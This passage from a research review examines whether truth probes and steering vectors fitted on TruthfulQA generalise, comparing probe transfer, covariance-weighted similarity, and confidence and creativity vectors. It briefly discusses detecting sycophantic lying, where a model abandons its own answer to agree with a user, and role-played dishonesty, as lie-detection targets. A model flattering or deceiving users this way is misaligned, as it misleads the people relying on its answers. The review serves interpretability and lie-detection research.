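Their mixed-training result is harder to explain away. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. No weighted sum of the six separate directions closed the gap, nor did a more complex classifier with 16 small networks. The suitable cut-off also shifted between datasets. With the default cut-off, probes accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers on an unseen dataset, and 69% at the 80th percentile across tests.

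*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that general and specific truth directions coexist. Its main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and short statements of five kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. For example, training on definitional statements gave an AUC of 0.99 on empirical ones. Nearly all the probes failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user, and on a set in which the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on the role-playing set had an AUC of 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

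A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each. The researchers take this as proof that general directions exist even when probes fail to transfer between pairs of domains. To isolate domain-specific directions, they removed the shared directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Many of these probes worked on their own domain but performed near chance on the others.

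The joint probe is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers trained it on every domain they tested it on. Suppose each of seven tasks had its own truth direction, perpendicular to the others, and true and false answers differed by four standard deviations along their task's direction. A probe fitted to one task would have an AUC of about 0.998 on that task. A probe made by adding the seven directions together would separate true from false answers on each task by $4/\sqrt{7} \approx 1.5$ standard deviations, if activations spread equally in all directions. Its AUC would be about 0.86 on all seven tasks, which would make it look general, but 0.50 on an eighth task with its own perpendicular direction.

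Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets fell only slightly short of the specialised ones, and they read that as a sum of separate directions. The same kind of result supports opposite claims in the two papers. Tests on tasks left out of training are what can separate them:

| Study | Training | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | TruthfulQA | 8 other datasets | 51% to 54% accuracy |
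| Liu and colleagues | 41 datasets | 8 datasets from other kinds of task | about 70% accuracy |
| Azizian and colleagues | 6 datasets | the 7th | substantially below a probe trained on the 7th |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | 1 kind of statement | the other 4 kinds | good transfer |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | 1 kind of statement | sycophantic lying | AUC about 0.55 |

These results can all be true. Six datasets may be too few to average out the features peculiar to each, and a prepared answer may be easier to judge than one the model has just written. The dispute is also partly about what counts as general, since 70% accuracy is much better than guessing but too low for a reliable truth detector.

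*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also offers a better measure of similarity. Ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, although activations hardly vary in most of them. Weighting by the covariance of the test data, $\Sigma$, gives

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between probes, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two probes with low ordinary cosine similarity can therefore sort answers in almost the same way.

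Similarity between probes under the weighted measure is more useful for lie detection than for steering. The measure ignores directions in which activations don't normally vary, but a steering vector can also shift activations along those directions. Two probes could therefore agree on every answer and still have different effects when used as steering vectors.

### Why a good probe may steer badly

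How well a direction classifies and how strongly it steers are different quantities. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations on true and false answers. The separation along $\theta$, in standard deviations, is

$$s(\theta) = \frac{\theta^\top(\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\sqrt{\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta}}$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's preference for the true answer, $\log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$, with respect to the activations. For a small push of strength $\alpha$, steering changes that preference by about $\alpha\, g^\top\theta$. This formula contains $g$ instead of the averages used in the first formula.

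A feature can predict truth well without affecting the model's answer. In an invented example with two features, the later layers use only feature 1 to choose an answer. True and false answers differ by 0.5 standard deviations on feature 1 and by 3 on feature 2. A probe on feature 2 is therefore right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for a probe on feature 1, but only adding to feature 1 changes the answer.

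Liu and colleagues found near-chance transfer, but they ran no interventions and left those to later work, so a TruthfulQA vector might still help on trivia. A vector can also change answers through something other than truth, so a better score wouldn't show that it tracks truth.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* does include a steering experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a checked version of SimpleQA. None of its directions came from TruthfulQA. The researchers paired each correct answer with the answer to another question of the same type, such as a different person's name, and measured the change in the log-probability gap between them. (They used a strength of −2. This points towards honesty if their probes treat lying as the positive class, as their description of the sycophancy data suggests.)

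Directions specific to one domain widened the log-probability gap between the correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction narrowed the gap by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. The specific directions helped mostly by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it raised the wrong answer's probability more.

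The effects were small, and smallest on the questions where the model assigned the wrong answer a higher probability. Only about a tenth of the questions were like that, because the wrong answers were names borrowed from other questions and were easy to reject. Steering mainly raised the probability of answers the model already had right. The test also didn't include a random direction for comparison, so it is unclear how much of a 0.05 change any disturbance would cause. Still, it is the most direct evidence that the direction that best detects falsehood across domains may be the wrong one to steer with.

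The researchers suggest that the general direction might be a superposition of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the output. They also offer the simpler explanation that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy hurt SimpleQA scores even more than the general one did.

### Vectors fitted on something else

Researchers can test whether a truth vector's effect is robust by trying it on a new dataset. To test whether the effect requires truth at all, they can steer on the same dataset with a vector unrelated to truth labels. The simplest such control is a random direction, and Li and colleagues found that steering along random directions had almost no effect on TruthfulQA scores.

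The ITI vector's advantage over a random direction rules out the idea that any large disturbance makes the model more truthful. However, a random direction is easy to beat. Each head's output has 128 dimensions, so a random direction has a typical cosine of only about 0.09 with any particular feature, whether caution, tone, negation or truth. Beating it shows that the ITI vector contains something meaningful, but not which of these features it contains. Vectors built for another purpose are a stricter test.

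**Confidence.** Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, built vectors from MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They asked each model to rate its chance of solving a problem, using 11 prompts that encouraged different levels of confidence, from low to high. For each problem, they subtracted the average activation on ratings below 25% from the average on ratings above 75%. The vector contains no information about which answers are right. They then applied the vector unchanged to other datasets. The cells give average stated confidence, in percent, with steering downwards, no steering and steering upwards.

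| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 / 21.9 / 75.7 | 6.0 / 24.2 / 76.5 | 3.6 / 18.7 / 76.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 12.9 / 43.2 / 85.4 | 10.8 / 41.0 / 85.0 | 8.1 / 33.8 / 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.2 / 59.6 / 62.9 | 52.7 / 59.2 / 64.3 | 58.3 / 64.0 / 68.8 |

The exact effect sizes are uncertain because another of the paper's tables lists Llama's unsteered confidence on TruthfulQA as 51.8% instead of 21.9%, with no explanation. But the effect is in the same direction for every model and dataset, which is more consistent transfer than any truth vector has shown.

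The models only rated their confidence and didn't answer the questions, so the table doesn't measure accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction that predicts stated confidence was almost perpendicular to the one that predicts actual accuracy, with a cosine below 0.04. Miao and Ungar found that stronger confidence steering lowered the model's accuracy when it had to solve a problem and rate itself in one go, though they give no figures.

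A vector that lowers confidence could raise TruthfulQA scores just by making "I have no comment" more likely. Nobody seems to have checked how much of ITI's vector lies in a confidence-lowering direction. Measuring its cosine similarity with a confidence vector from the same heads would be an easy first step.

In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that matter most for writing stories. They replaced the output of one attention head, or a quarter of one feed-forward block, with its average value and measured how much less creative the stories became. They then replaced the outputs of the ten most important components in the same way while the model answered 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

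Removing several of these components raised exact-match accuracy more than nearly all of 200 random removals did. Glazer and colleagues show only the components that beat this control, so it is unclear how typical they are of the ten. Answer length hardly changed, so it does not explain the gain. Some corrected answers look like recovered facts, such as "Narcolepsy" in place of "Cataplexy". Others look more like a change in how the model answers. For example, when asked how many members Nigeria's House of Representatives has, the original model describes the legislature, while the altered one gives the number.

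They also built a steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for a creative story and the other for a plain one. Steering away from creativity raised TriviaQA accuracy from 50.2% to 54.2% on one model and from 45.0% to 50.0% on the other. Steering towards it lowered accuracy to 44.0% and 33.8%. The losses are stronger evidence of an effect than the gains, which are a little noisy, since the first model showed no gain at three quarters of the full strength.

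A vector made from story prompts, without any true or false labels, improved written trivia answers by 4 or 5 points. The best published result for a frozen TruthfulQA vector on written TriviaQA or Natural Questions answers is a gain of about 2 points, and *TruthFlow* found losses. These results aren't directly comparable because the studies differ in models and scoring. But since a vector made without truth labels can improve trivia answers, a gain on trivia is poor evidence that a vector represents truth.

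Glazer and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that creativity and hallucination share a mechanism. They report a cosine of 0.74 on Qwen and 0.69 on Llama between the creativity vector and one separating wrong from right TriviaQA answers. They used a positive-sentiment vector as an unrelated control, but on Qwen it had cosines of −0.46 and −0.39 with the other two. Removing the sentiment component from both Qwen vectors would still leave a cosine of about 0.69, so sentiment accounts for little of the overlap. The overlap could reflect a general willingness to make things up, or a plain, direct style of answering.

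*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) describes steering three models towards mentioning, in their written reasoning, misleading cues planted in multiple-choice questions. One such cue was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. The study covers every pairing of its training and test datasets, a comparison that is missing for plain ITI, although mentioning a cue is not the same as truthfulness in TruthfulQA's sense.

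On Gemma-3 12B, the only model where steering reliably worked, vectors fitted and tested on the same dataset raised the share of answers mentioning the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science). Across all three models, when the researchers applied a vector to a different dataset, its effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of that dataset's own vector, but only 0.22 with the applied vector's effect on the dataset it was fitted on. Part of the 0.97 comes from shared noise, since both effects use the same test questions. Splitting the questions in half to remove that noise left a correlation of about 0.75.

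Here transfer depended mostly on how easily the target score moved. For Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from BBH and MMLU worked on GPQA but had no effect on the datasets they came from. Similarly, the published ITI model in *TruthX* gained on Natural Questions but not on TruthfulQA. The training dataset matters much more in Liao and colleagues' grid, but they trained networks that adjust the vector to each question. Running plain ITI on the same grid would show which pattern it follows.

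Nguyen, Cox and colleagues also directly compared probes with steering. Across the four kinds of cue on GPQA, they found no relationship between how well a probe detected that a model had mentioned the cue and how well steering worked.

### Three readings of the TruthfulQA vector

A direction fitted on TruthfulQA could represent truth in general, a tendency to reject misconceptions, or a change in tone or confidence. We would expect different results outside TruthfulQA in each case.

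| Test | General truth signal | Rejecting misconceptions | Tone or confidence | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA probe on other datasets | sorts answers well | close to guessing | depends on how answers sound | close to guessing on most |
| Two-way choice on trivia | improves | little change | could go either way | usually improves |
| Written trivia answers | more correct | little change | more or fewer refusals | small gains or clear losses |
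| Caution on TruthfulQA | no fixed prediction | more denials | moves with the vector | rises in some models, falls in others |

The idea that the direction captures a general truth signal is the most attractive interpretation and has the least direct support. The best evidence for it is the multiple-choice gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. But a strong general signal should also have appeared in Liu and colleagues' probes, even allowing for a misplaced cut-off, and in written answers to the same trivia questions.

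The idea that the direction captures a habit of rejecting misconceptions fits well with the probe results and the frequent negations in TruthfulQA's true answers. It does not easily explain the multiple-choice gains, since both options are usually names or phrases and neither contains a denial. It also does not explain why Zou and colleagues could raise TruthfulQA scores with a vector derived from ordinary instructions rather than popular myths.

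The idea that the direction captures tone and confidence can account for the most results, partly because it is so flexible. If the vector picks up a different mixture in each model, this idea can explain why the same method makes LLaMA-7B decline more questions and Llama 3.1 decline fewer. *StyliTruth*, which presents a method for steering an answer's style, adds a possible mechanism. It finds that some attention heads carry both style and truth, so pushing such a head towards truth would also change the style. Nobody has tested the idea by removing the confidence or style component from an ITI vector and measuring the effect of what remains.

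A direction fitted on TruthfulQA probably captures a mixture of general truth and features specific to that dataset, with the general part being small. Liu and colleagues' data suggest that fitting on more datasets would enlarge the general part. A mean-difference vector fitted on ten examples from each of 41 datasets would need only 410 labelled answers, and the quirks of each dataset would partly cancel. The vector might still steer badly, as the general direction did on SimpleQA.

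To find out, researchers could steer one model with this vector, the TruthfulQA vector, a confidence vector and a creativity vector, each at a strength that raises the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. They could then remove the confidence component from the TruthfulQA vector $\theta$, with $c$ as the unit confidence direction:

$$\theta' = \theta - (\theta^\top c)\,c$$

If $\theta'$ still improves TruthfulQA but no longer changes how often the model declines to answer, confidence wasn't the main cause of the gain. If the improvement disappears, what researchers have called truthfulness steering on that model mostly changed how willing it was to commit to an answer.
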